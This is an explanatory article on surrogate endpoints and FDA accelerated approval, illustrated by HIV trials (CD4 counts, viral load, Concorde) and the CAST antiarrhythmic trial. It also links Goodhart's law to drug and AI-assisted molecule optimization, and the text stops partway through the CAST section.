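# Surrogate endpoints, accelerated approval and the risk of optimizing drugs for the wrong measure

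## What a surrogate endpoint is and what accelerated approval allows

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a drug trial uses in place of the result patients care about, such as living longer or avoiding a stroke. Most surrogates are laboratory values, scans or tumour measurements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long approved some drugs based on surrogates. Since 1992, a pathway called accelerated approval has also allowed the FDA to approve drugs based on a surrogate before anyone has firmly established that improving it helps patients. Some drugs approved on surrogates did help patients, but others improved only the measurement, and in a few trials people taking the drug died sooner than those not taking it.

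### Blood pressure and stroke

A trial's endpoint is the variable that statisticians analyse to answer the trial's question. A clinical endpoint directly measures how patients feel, function or survive, such as pain relief, ability to walk or death. A biomarker is a measured biological characteristic, such as a cholesterol level or the width of a tumour on a scan. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, excludes from "biomarker" any measure of how a person feels, functions or survives, so the two categories do not overlap. A surrogate endpoint is a measure, nearly always a biomarker, that researchers use in place of a clinical endpoint because they expect it to predict clinical benefit.

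Blood pressure is a familiar example of a surrogate endpoint. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, and people take pills for it to avoid a stroke. A blood pressure reading is a biomarker, and it serves as a surrogate for stroke when a trial of a new pill uses the fall in that reading as its main result. It is a good surrogate because trials of many different drugs have shown that lowering blood pressure reduces strokes and heart disease (FDA, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions*, 2024).

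The same document, a draft guidance for drug companies, gives fever as the opposite case. Infection raises body temperature, and a fever-reducing drug lowers it, but the drop does not predict the drug's effect on the infection. So for a biomarker to be a useful surrogate, the size of a drug's effect on it must predict how much patients benefit; a close link to the disease is not enough. The FDA considers evidence of this relationship the strongest support a surrogate can have, but acknowledges that such evidence often does not exist for rare diseases.

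### Smaller and shorter trials

Researchers use surrogates because clinical events are often rare or late. Suppose that one in a hundred patients has a stroke each year and that a new drug cuts the rate by a fifth. By the usual formula, a placebo-controlled trial needs about 630 strokes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect at the 5 percent significance level. Observing that many in three years takes roughly 23,000 patients. A trial that instead looks for a difference of 5 millimetres of mercury in blood pressure, in patients whose readings have a standard deviation of 15, needs about 280 patients and can finish in months.

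The time that surrogates save varies by disease. In cancer, they cut clinical development by about 11 months compared with waiting for overall survival (the time from entering a trial to death from any cause), according to an evaluation cited by Dawoud, Naci and colleagues in *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation*. That is a large gain for a dying patient, but only if the drug works. Dawoud and colleagues criticize the practice and would limit surrogates to chronic diseases in which clinical endpoints take infeasibly long to measure.

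Even when a surrogate is sound, the smaller and shorter trials it allows are less likely to detect side effects that are rare or slow to appear. The FDA therefore knows less about a drug's harms when it approves the drug.

### Two legal uses of a surrogate

US law lets the FDA rely on a surrogate in two ways, which differ in how much evidence must connect the surrogate to patients.

Traditional approval is based on a drug's effect on a clinical endpoint or a validated surrogate. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines a surrogate as validated if it has a clear mechanistic rationale and clinical data provide strong evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific clinical benefit. Blood pressure meets this definition, so the FDA does not require a company whose drug lowers it to run another trial proving that the drug prevents strokes.

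Accelerated approval is for surrogates that fall short of this standard. Biology or epidemiology gives good reason to expect that the surrogate predicts benefit, but there are too few clinical data to confirm it. Robert Temple drew this distinction while at the FDA in the 1980s, according to *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a policy group that wants faster and more plentiful trials. The agency wrote the distinction into a regulation in December 1992, during the HIV/AIDS epidemic, and Congress put the pathway into statute five years later.

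The statute applies to drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. A drug must show an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", or on a clinical endpoint that can be measured earlier than death or irreversible harm, though few of the disputed cases depend on the second option. The FDA must consider how severe and how rare the condition is and whether patients have other treatments. There is no numerical threshold for "reasonably likely". The FDA calls it a matter of judgment that depends on biological plausibility and the available evidence, and declines to set a general standard for sufficient evidence because each case differs.

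A drug given accelerated approval must meet the same statutory standard of effectiveness as any other, which is substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled trials. The evidence is weaker in that it concerns the surrogate rather than the benefit to patients. A company may have proved beyond reasonable doubt that its drug shrinks tumours, but the FDA still has to guess whether the shrinkage lengthens anyone's life, so the company must run another trial.

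Most surrogate-based approvals in cancer are regular approvals, not accelerated ones. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes a *JAMA* study which found that most adult cancer drug approvals of the past two decades were regular approvals, based on surrogates, for expanded uses of a drug. The law does not automatically require the makers of those drugs to prove benefit later.

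### From application to conversion or withdrawal

Early in development, a company seeking accelerated approval discusses with the FDA which surrogate its first trial will measure and how a later trial, called the confirmatory trial, will test whether patients benefit. The company then runs the first trial and submits the results. FDA reviewers judge whether the drug changes the surrogate, whether that change is reasonably likely to predict benefit, and whether the drug is safe enough to sell. They may ask a committee of outside experts for advice.

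In the summer of 2026, for example, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Tudriqev, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma that has progressed despite earlier immunotherapy. The agency had turned the application down twice before an advisory committee backed it by 10 votes to 3. The surrogate was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Of 91 patients who took Tudriqev with the cancer drug nivolumab, 22 (24.2 percent) responded, according to Asianet Newsable's *Replimune’s First Commercial Drug Arrives*.

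By the day it grants accelerated approval, the FDA specifies requirements for the confirmatory trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The label must state that the drug's clinical benefit is uncertain, and the company must send its advertising to the FDA before using it.

Under the 1992 regulation, the company must study the drug further "to verify and describe its clinical benefit". This confirmatory trial is normally randomized and has a clinical endpoint. Enrolling patients can be hard once the drug is on the market, because they can get it from their doctor and few will accept an even chance of receiving something else. Companies commonly get around this by testing the drug at an earlier stage of the same disease or by enrolling most of the patients before approval. Under reforms that Congress passed in 2022, the FDA can require the trial to be underway before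 it approves the drug.

Until the confirmatory trial produces results, patients take the drug without knowing whether it helps. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) puts the median time from accelerated approval to verified benefit in cancer at about three years. Replimune expects an interim analysis in the second half of 2027 and complete survival data in 2030. It also expects its current cash to run out early in 2027, so the confirmatory trial depends on the company raising more money.

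If the confirmatory trial verifies the benefit, the FDA releases the company from its obligation, and the drug in effect converts to traditional approval. The FDA generally expects this trial to measure a clinical endpoint, but it sometimes accepts longer follow-up on the same surrogate. Dawoud and colleagues object that companies often "confirm" one surrogate with another, citing the lung cancer drug crizotinib, whose trials before and after approval both used surrogates.

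The FDA may withdraw the approval if the trial fails, if the company does not pursue the trial diligently, if other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or if the company promotes the drug with false claims. The statute leaves this decision to the agency, so a failed trial does not automatically remove a drug. Before withdrawing an approval, the agency must notify the company and explain its reasons, invite public comment, and offer the company a meeting and a written appeal. The company can also demand an advisory committee hearing if none has taken place, or it can give up the approval voluntarily. For cancer drugs, the FDA's *Project Confirm* publishes separate lists of accelerated approvals that are ongoing, verified and withdrawn.

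The FDA's fullest account of these steps is still the 2024 draft. The agency had not published a final version as of May, according to a guest column in Clinical Leader (2026).

### The FDA's table of accepted surrogates

Congress also requires the FDA to publish the surrogates it accepts. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* has four parts, which separate adults from children and cancer from everything else. Each row names a disease, a patient population, a surrogate, the type of approval it can support and the mechanism of the drugs concerned. The agency must update the table every six months. These rows are typical:

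| Disease | Surrogate endpoint | Type of approval | Drug mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Blood pressure | Traditional | Any |
| Type 2 diabetes | Haemoglobin A1c (average blood sugar) | Traditional | Glucose-lowering |
| HIV infection | Undetectable HIV RNA in plasma | Traditional | Antiviral |
| Early Alzheimer's disease | Reduction in amyloid plaques | Accelerated | Monoclonal antibody |
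| Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Dystrophin in skeletal muscle | Accelerated | Antisense oligonucleotide |
| Various solid tumours | Progression-free survival | Either | Any |

The mechanism column matters because a surrogate that works for one class of drug may mislead for another. The FDA warns companies not to assume that a listed surrogate will be acceptable in a different setting. Some rows describe surrogates that the FDA expects to accept but that have not yet supported an approval.

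The FDA says its table leaves out any surrogate that once supported an accelerated approval if confirmatory trials then failed to show the expected benefit. The table still lists delivery before 37 weeks of pregnancy as a surrogate for progesterone-like drugs, which seems inconsistent with this rule. Dawoud and colleagues name one of these drugs, hydroxyprogesterone caproate, among those that improved a surrogate without improving the outcome it stood for, in this case the health of newborns. They also criticize the FDA for listing surrogates without any information on how well each one predicts clinical benefit.

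### How to read a hazard ratio

Researchers who count deaths, strokes or heart attacks usually report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of the event in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, a ratio below 1 favours the treatment, and a ratio above 1 means that treated patients had the event at a higher rate.

A hazard ratio of 0.75 for death means that, at any given time, treated patients who are still alive are dying at three-quarters the rate of surviving patients in the control group. It does not mean that they live 25 percent longer, or that the drug saves a quarter of them. The number of deaths prevented depends on how many patients would have died without the drug. If half of the control group dies within a year, a constant ratio of 0.75 implies that about 40 percent of the treated group dies, or nine to ten fewer deaths per hundred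 patients. If only 2 percent of the control group dies, the same ratio implies about one fewer death per two hundred patients.

The estimate comes with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A ratio of 0.75 with an interval from 0.60 to 0.94 is decent evidence of benefit. If the interval instead runs from 0.50 to 1.12, the drug might halve the death rate or raise it slightly.

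The meaning of a hazard ratio also depends on which event it describes. Progression-free survival is the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies, whichever comes first. A drug can have a hazard ratio of 0.5 for progression-free survival and 1.0 for overall survival, which means it delayed tumour growth but did not help patients live longer on average.

### Goodhart's law and the incentive to aim at a surrogate

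Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down when the authorities based decisions on them. This usually happens because a measure nobody is targeting changes mostly for reasons that also affect the goal, whereas selecting for high scores also favors ways of scoring well that have nothing to do with the goal. There are exceptions. Drug companies have targeted blood pressure for decades, with many kinds of drug, and it still predicts strokes.

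A surrogate endpoint is a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for a goal. It is also a target, because approval depends on it. A company can choose the compound and dose that move the surrogate furthest and drop whatever fails to move it. Surrogates also influence where companies invest. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where 92 percent of FDA approvals relied on short-term surrogates, with solid tumours, where 53 percent did. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment, which the study attributed to shorter trials. The two groups of cancers differ in other ways, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but companies are unlikely to ignore the endpoint that decides whether they can sell a drug.

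How far a proxy diverges from its goal depends partly on optimization pressure, meaning how hard someone selects or adjusts candidates to score well on the proxy. An AI designer, an AI system that proposes drug targets or molecules and improves them against a score, can apply far more pressure than a chemist who compares a few dozen compounds, because it can work through many more candidates. Its score often comes from a predictor, a computer model that estimates a property of a molecule or a patient without measuring it. The score is then a proxy for a laboratory result, which is itself a proxy for what happens to a patient.

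## HIV drugs: a weak surrogate replaced by a better one

Accelerated approval began with HIV drugs, the area where surrogates have helped patients most. The FDA first relied on a weak surrogate, the number of CD4 cells in a patient's blood. About six years later it accepted a better one, the amount of virus in the blood, as grounds for full approval.

### CD4 counts and the approval of didanosine

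CD4 cells are white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. HIV destroys them over years, and as their number falls, the patient loses the ability to fight off infections that healthy people barely notice. Doctors diagnose AIDS when an infected person has fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood or develops a listed infection, cancer or other condition, according to the FDA's 2015 guidance for drug companies, *Human Immunodeficiency Virus-1 Infection*. Because a low count means the patient is in danger, it seemed reasonable to assume that raising it with a drug would reduce the danger.

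The FDA approved the first HIV drug, zidovudine (AZT), in 1987 without relying on that assumption. In a placebo-controlled trial, the drug had reduced deaths among people with advanced disease within an average of four months. The benefit was clear so quickly only because untreated patients were dying so fast. But zidovudine was toxic, and it could not control the virus for long. Activists from the protest group ACT UP demanded faster access to experimental drugs, and their confrontations with officials shortened the approval process by two or more years, according to *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, a history of US policy on HIV.

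The next drug to benefit was didanosine, or ddI, which the FDA approved in October 1991. Its maker, Bristol-Myers Squibb, had only safety trials and very preliminary data on efficacy. The trade publication BioWorld described the approval as the agency's first based on surrogate markers. CD4 counts had risen slightly in people taking didanosine while they kept falling in people taking zidovudine. The activist organization Treatment Action Group later recalled in *TAG at 20* that nobody yet knew whether the rise helped patients. The FDA's advisory committee recommended the drug only for patients who could not take zidovudine or for whom it had failed. Two of the eight members voted against even this limited use, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Urges FDA to Allow New AIDS Drug on Market*.

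Three trials with more than 2,300 patients were already under way, and the approval was conditional on their clinical results confirming what the surrogates suggested, according to the Pink Sheet, a newsletter on drug regulation. In April 1992 the committee saw preliminary data from patients who had either switched to didanosine (ddI) or stayed on zidovudine, and concluded that the approval had been right. The Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Squibb's Videx ddI Receives Expanded Indication* reported that the FDA could have forced the drug off the market if the data had not supported the approval. BioWorld quoted David Kessler, then the FDA commissioner, as saying, "We took a risk when we approved ddI."

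That same month the FDA published its proposed accelerated approval rule, and Kessler called the didanosine decision a model for it. *Recent Trends in Medicaid Spending and Use of Drugs* reports 40 accelerated approvals in the pathway's first decade, including 16 for HIV and 12 for cancer.

### The Concorde trial

Concorde, a larger trial in Britain, Ireland and France, soon cast doubt on CD4 counts as a surrogate. It compared starting zidovudine at once with waiting, in people who had HIV but no symptoms. An American trial, *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990), had stopped early because the drug delayed AIDS over about a year of follow-up. That was a short time for a disease that often takes many years to cause symptoms.

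Between 1988 and 1991 the investigators randomly assigned 1,749 people to zidovudine or an identical placebo, and they followed them for a median of 3.3 years. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. People on placebo switched to zidovudine if they developed AIDS or its milder forerunner, AIDS-related complex. From October 1989 doctors could also switch anyone whose CD4 count stayed below 500. The trial therefore compared immediate treatment with deferred treatment, and the Concorde Coordinating Committee (1994), in *Concorde*, reported these results:

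| | Immediate zidovudine | Deferred zidovudine |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 877 | 872 |
| Median change in CD4 count at 3 months (cells per microlitre) | +20 | −9 |
| Estimated survival at 3 years | 92% | 94% |
| Deaths | 96 | 76 |
| AIDS or death | 176 | 171 |
| Stopped the trial capsules because of side effects | 99 | 38 |

Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts about 30 cells higher for at least three years, a gap far too consistent to be chance, but it had no detectable survival benefit. The extra deaths in the immediate group may well be chance, since the ratio of the two death rates was 1.26, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.70. Some of them, such as deaths from overdoses and accidents, probably had nothing to do with HIV or the drug. So Concorde is poor evidence that early zidovudine killed people, but fairly good evidence against a useful survival benefit. The investigators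 thought it unlikely that they had missed a reduction of more than 9 percent in deaths.

The investigators would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had judged the drug by CD4 counts. Patients in the immediate group, for example, took significantly longer to lose half their CD4 cells. The investigators warned that such an analysis might have stopped the trial early "with a false-positive result".

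Although 418 people in the deferred group eventually took zidovudine, that group spent only 16 percent of its time on the drug before the onset of AIDS or AIDS-related complex, compared with 81 percent for the immediate group. Late switching would have narrowed any difference in illness between the groups, but it should also have narrowed the difference in CD4 counts. The CD4 difference persisted, yet no difference in illness appeared.

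The investigators could not explain the mismatch, but they suggested that zidovudine might push poorly functioning CD4 cells into the bloodstream, raising the count without strengthening the immune system, or that the increase was too small and brief to matter. The timing fits the second explanation. CD4 counts in the immediate group rose for six months and then fell faster than in the deferred group for the next six. Fewer people in the immediate group became ill during the first year, mostly because AIDS-related complex developed later, but this advantage disappeared afterwards. Among participants who met the American trial's entry criteria, 24 of 505 on immediate treatment had progressed or died in the first 55 weeks, compared with 37 of 509 on deferred treatment. The American trial may therefore have found a real one-year benefit that did not last three years.

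*A controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine* (1992), which studied people who already had symptoms, found that early treatment delayed AIDS but, as in Concorde, did not improve survival.

### How weak a surrogate CD4 was

CD4 counts still helped doctors judge how much danger a patient was in, but they were much worse at predicting which drugs would help. A patient with a CD4 count of 100 is in far more danger than one with a count of 600, and the Concorde investigators called the count's value for prognosis "beyond dispute".

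*CD4 cell count as a surrogate endpoint in HIV clinical trials* (1998), a meta-analysis of 15 American trials, put a number on this weakness. The change in CD4 count after six months accounted for only about 16 percent of the difference between treatments in their effect on AIDS or death over two years, and about 10 percent for death alone. Most of what the drugs did to patients, good or bad, did not show up in the early count. (Estimates of this kind have statistical problems of their own, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for AIDS or death was 26 percent.)

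The same analysis found that large CD4 differences were more reliable predictors of clinical benefit. A treatment that beat another by at least 30 or 40 cells very probably also did better at preventing AIDS or death. Concorde's gap of about 30 cells was at the bottom of that range, so zidovudine may have been a borderline case in which the CD4 difference failed to predict the clinical outcome.

The FDA kept approving drugs on this kind of evidence for a while. In May 1994 an advisory committee backed another drug, stavudine, although it could not say who would benefit or exactly how safe the drug was. Activists at the hearing were troubled by the guidelines for faster approval that they had fought for, according to Treatment Action Group's *Specter of Fast Track Review Haunts Those Who Spawned It*.

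### Viral load

HIV carries its genes as RNA, and a viral load test counts the copies of that RNA in a millilitre of plasma, the liquid part of blood. When accurate tests became available in the 1990s, researchers learned that the virus multiplies extremely fast (*Plasma Viral Load Testing in the Management of HIV Infection*). They measure changes in viral load in powers of ten, or logs. A fall from 100,000 copies to 10,000 is one log, and a half-log fall is roughly threefold.

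By then, researchers could check the new measure against many finished trials. Marschner, Collier and colleagues (1998), in *Use of changes in plasma levels of human immunodeficiency virus type 1*, combined data on 1,330 patients from seven trials. The further a patient's viral load fell in the first six months of treatment, the lower the risk of a new AIDS-defining illness or death. A given fall was associated with the same proportional reduction in risk whether the patient's initial viral load was high or low. *The use of plasma HIV RNA as a study endpoint* (1999), by a group of company, university and government scientists, extended this work to more than 5,000 patients. It reported that even a half-log reduction, about the size of the test's own measurement error, was associated with a lower risk, and that larger and longer reductions were associated with still lower risks.

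These analyses mostly compared patients with one another, but patients whose viral load falls may also be the ones who take their pills reliably or were healthier to begin with. A stricter test is whether, in randomized trials, the treatment that lowers viral load more also prevents more illness. The FDA's analysis of 12 trials with clinical endpoints found that when one treatment lowered viral load by half a log more than another, patients on it also tended to have less disease progression.

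The most demanding analysis pooled 16 randomized trials of zidovudine and related drugs. Among individual patients, each tenfold fall in viral load was associated with a 51 percent lower hazard of AIDS or death. But similar differences between treatments in viral load and CD4 count could accompany different effects on AIDS and deaths. When the analysis included both measures, only the CD4 difference still predicted which treatment did better. This complicates the view that viral load was a better surrogate than CD4 count. The weakness of these older drugs may partly explain the result. Only about a fifth of patients had more than a tenfold fall in viral load after 24 weeks, which made it hard to see the effects of strong suppression.

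### The FDA's change of endpoint

In July 1997 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether viral load could support traditional approval as well as accelerated approval. Until then, traditional approval of an HIV drug had required a trial with death or disease progression as its endpoint. But combinations of three or more drugs had made these events so rare that such a trial would have needed to be very large or very long. It might also have had to keep some patients on treatment their doctors knew was inferior.

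The committee agreed to the change. A reduction in viral load over about 24 weeks would support accelerated approval, and suppression lasting at least 48 weeks would support traditional approval. The committee also wanted the direction of change in CD4 counts to be consistent with viral load, which kept the older surrogate as a check.

Despite that outcome, many committee members worried that viral load did not capture everything a treatment did to patients, as the HIV activist Jules Levin recorded at the time (Levin, in *Report of Day 2 From FDA ADAC Hearing on Using Viral Load*). The FDA's speaker said the plan did not require anyone to accept viral load as a validated surrogate. Companies could put a drug's effect on viral load on its label, but they would need clinical data to claim a clinical benefit.

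The FDA has since become much more confident in viral load. Its 2015 guidance calls viral load a validated surrogate and lets companies go straight to traditional approval. By then, every HIV drug that had received accelerated approval had gone on to receive traditional approval, and few other diseases have a record close to that. The record is a little less impressive because the confirmatory trials for later drugs measured viral suppression at 48 weeks instead of 24. Those trials showed that the effect lasts, but they did not test again whether suppression keeps people alive.

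Patient outcomes provide better support. Illness and deaths from AIDS fell dramatically once doctors began using combination therapy to suppress the virus as far as possible. Two large randomized trials also counted clinical outcomes. In the SMART trial, patients who kept the virus suppressed continuously had a lower risk of progression than patients who stopped treatment until their CD4 count fell to a set level. Concorde had made many doctors and activists reluctant to recommend early treatment, according to *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, a history of the dispute. The START trial tested early treatment again, using modern drugs that could keep the virus suppressed. *Effect of immediate initiation of antiretroviral therapy* reports that 4,685 people with no symptoms and a CD4 count above 500 either started treatment at once or waited until the count fell to 350. In 2015 the trial's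 monitoring board concluded that the trial had shown immediate treatment to be better.

### Why viral load worked

HIV causes AIDS, and HIV drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying. A viral load test measures how much virus is in the blood, so a drug is unlikely to improve the result without also affecting the cause of the disease. A CD4 count is a less direct measure. It reflects how many immune cells are in the blood at one moment, which depends on the virus but also on how cells move around the body, and it does not show how well those cells work. The FDA's guidance therefore covers drugs that attack the virus and excludes treatments that try to repair the immune system by other means.

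A sensible mechanism alone would not have been enough to validate viral load as a surrogate, since CD4 counts had one too. Viral load could also be checked against trials, partly because of the FDA's earlier caution. Before 1997, the FDA required clinical endpoints for traditional approval, so companies ran trials that counted illness and deaths, and the FDA's analysis used 12 that they had submitted to win approval. Timing also helped, because patients in the early 1990s still fell ill often enough for trials to detect differences between treatments, which was no longer true a few years later. At a meeting of the Forum for Collaborative HIV Research, one presenter claimed in slides that no other surrogate in drug development had received "as rigorous confirmation".

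### What viral load does not measure

A drug can suppress HIV completely and still harm the patient. In *Virologic and regimen termination surrogate end points in AIDS clinical trials*, Gilbert, DeGruttola and colleagues (2001) pointed out that viral load does not always reflect toxic effects or resistance to several drugs, which leaves patients with fewer future treatment options. They considered an alternative endpoint that accounts for these harms by measuring when patients have to stop a regimen.

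A drug can have toxic effects that counts of virus or CD4 cells would not reveal. Didanosine, for example, can damage the nerves in the hands and feet, and *Didanosine therapy in patients intolerant of or failing zidovudine therapy* reported that this happened at lower cumulative doses than earlier studies had found.

Companies collect safety data separately, but the trials are short for drugs that people take for life. Most accelerated approvals of HIV drugs had relied on safety data from at least 400 to 500 patients treated for about six months, according to the FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements*. A group of roughly that size gives a reasonable chance of detecting a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred. In 1997, Levin and other activists asked for follow-up data at three, five and ten years.

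## The CAST trial: drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats and increased deaths

In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that the heart drugs encainide and flecainide more than doubled the death rate in people who had had a heart attack. The drugs did improve their surrogate endpoint, the number of extra heartbeats a person has after a heart attack. This was a worse result than that of zidovudine, which raised CD4 counts without lengthening lives.

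### The arrhythmia suppression hypothesis

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle and disturbs the electrical signals that make the rest contract. Many survivors then have early extra beats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients often feel little or nothing, but researchers who followed survivors found that those with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, even after allowing for how well the heart pumped. Many of these deaths were sudden and came from ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping and the patient dies within minutes unless given an electric shock.

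NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) describes how doctors reasoned that antiarrhythmic drugs should prevent sudden death, because extra beats meant a higher risk of sudden death and the drugs could suppress them. The idea was plausible because an extra beat can trigger fibrillation in a damaged heart. It was also easy to act on, since a patient could wear a portable recorder for a day before and after treatment and the doctor could compare the number of extra beats.

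This reasoning was sound only if the extra beats caused the deaths. They might instead have been a sign of damaged heart muscle, in which case a drug could suppress them without reducing the risk of death. The available trials were too small to settle the question, and a systematic review in 1983 found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. Even the cardiologist Bernard Lown, who had promoted the idea that extra beats trigger sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed them suppressed.

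### How encainide and flecainide came into use

The FDA approved the two drugs for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias and for less severe ones that caused symptoms, if the doctor judged that the benefit outweighed the known risk of worsening the rhythm. Neither use covered a heart attack survivor who had extra beats and felt fine. But the FDA does not control what doctors prescribe, and the drugs became very popular for suppressing harmless-looking extra beats. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) says that advertisements in medical journals played down the risk of drug-induced arrhythmias. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs, according to the manufacturers. A third drug, moricizine, was still experimental.

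Companies had needed to show only that the drugs suppressed extra beats. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of why. The FDA and the companies organized a conference to decide whether trials should measure deaths or only suppression. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who led the expert panel, had support from several drug companies and repeatedly cut off discussion when critics questioned the hypothesis that suppression would prevent deaths. The FDA accepted suppression as the endpoint, although several of its staff acknowledged that it did not guarantee a benefit. Leefmann assumes Holman's history is correct for the sake of a philosophical argument and does not check it. If it is right, the companies helped create the apparent consensus among cardiologists.

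### The objection to a placebo group

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, first ran a pilot study in which 502 patients took one of four drugs or a placebo. The study showed that drugs could suppress the extra beats, but it was not designed to test whether the drugs saved lives. The institute then planned CAST to test that.

Many doctors thought a placebo group would be unethical. In *Assumptions and the CAST Trial* (2009), the cardiologist Eric Van De Graaff recalled that prominent colleagues called it malpractice to withhold antiarrhythmics from heart attack patients with frequent extra beats. Their objection would have been sound if the drugs had been known to save lives, but doctors knew only that the drugs suppressed extra beats. They were so sure that suppressing extra beats would prevent deaths that they saw no need to test it.

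### A trial of patients who had already responded

Recruitment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, which planned to randomize 4,400 people. To enrol, patients needed at least six extra heartbeats an hour and some weakening of the heart, measured by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the ventricle that each beat pumps out. This fraction had to be 55 percent or less if the heart attack was within the past 90 days, and 40 percent or less if it was older.

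The first phase was open-label, meaning that patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. Each patient tried one or more of the drugs while investigators recorded their heartbeat. According to the institute's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients could continue only if they tolerated a drug and it reduced their extra beats by at least 80 percent and their short runs of rapid ventricular beats by at least 90 percent. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase and 1,727 (75 percent) had qualified to continue.

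The investigators then randomly assigned each of these patients to the drug that had suppressed their irregular heartbeats or to a matching placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. Patients in both groups had therefore already responded to treatment on the surrogate measure, and those assigned to placebo stopped taking a drug that had worked by that measure.

This design should have favoured the drugs because it excluded patients whose extra beats persisted, patients who could not tolerate treatment and anyone who died during the open-label phase. The drugs had suppressed extra beats in the remaining patients, so a failure to suppress them cannot explain the result. A company seeking approval based on suppression would have counted all of these remaining patients as successes.

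### More deaths on the drugs

The trial's independent safety board reviewed the data on 11 April 1989, and the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part later that month. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on either drug had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, put the relative risk of death at 2.5, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. For arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests together, the relative risk was 3.6.

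The final report in 1991 added late-arriving data. The totals, which also appear in NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), were 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

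That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated for ten months. But non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure and second heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for ordinary side effects would have seen no warning.

Pratt and Moye (1990) pointed out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that company records on more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs gave no indication of so serious a danger. Nobody had noticed it earlier partly because heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly without any drug, and a doctor who loses a patient this way will usually blame the disease. Only a comparison with similar untreated patients can show that too many are dying. The excess deaths were also spread over the whole follow-up, so close monitoring during the first days of treatment would have missed most of them.

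Pratt and Moye also noticed that the placebo group's rate of arrhythmic death was unusually low, about the same as earlier trials had recorded in heart attack survivors with no ventricular arrhythmia. A placebo rate that was low by chance could make the drugs look somewhat worse than they were, but the confidence interval allows for chance and still excludes anything below a 60 percent increase in deaths. Another possible explanation is that people whose extra beats are easy to suppress are healthier to begin with. If so, a doctor who compared patients who responded to treatment with those who did not would have seen fewer deaths among the responders and credited the drug.

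### CAST-II and moricizine

The data on moricizine in April 1989 did not show a significant increase in deaths, so the investigators continued with that drug alone, under the name CAST-II. They changed the protocol to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). All patients now had an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less and had suffered their heart attack 4 to 90 days earlier. Doctors could also use a higher dose.

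The most useful change in CAST-II was adding a control group to the opening phase. Everyone in the first trial had taken a drug during this phase, so the investigators couldn't tell whether the drugs were causing early deaths. In the first 14 days of CAST-II, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

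The investigators stopped CAST-II in August 1991 because of these early deaths and because they calculated a less than 8 percent chance that finishing the trial would show a survival benefit. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo had died or had a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investigators called the drug "not only ineffective but also harmful", as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), but almost all the evidence of harm comes from the first two weeks.

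### How the drugs may have killed

The investigators wrote in 1991 that they did not know how the drugs increased deaths. The leading explanation since then involves ischaemia, a shortage of blood in the heart muscle.

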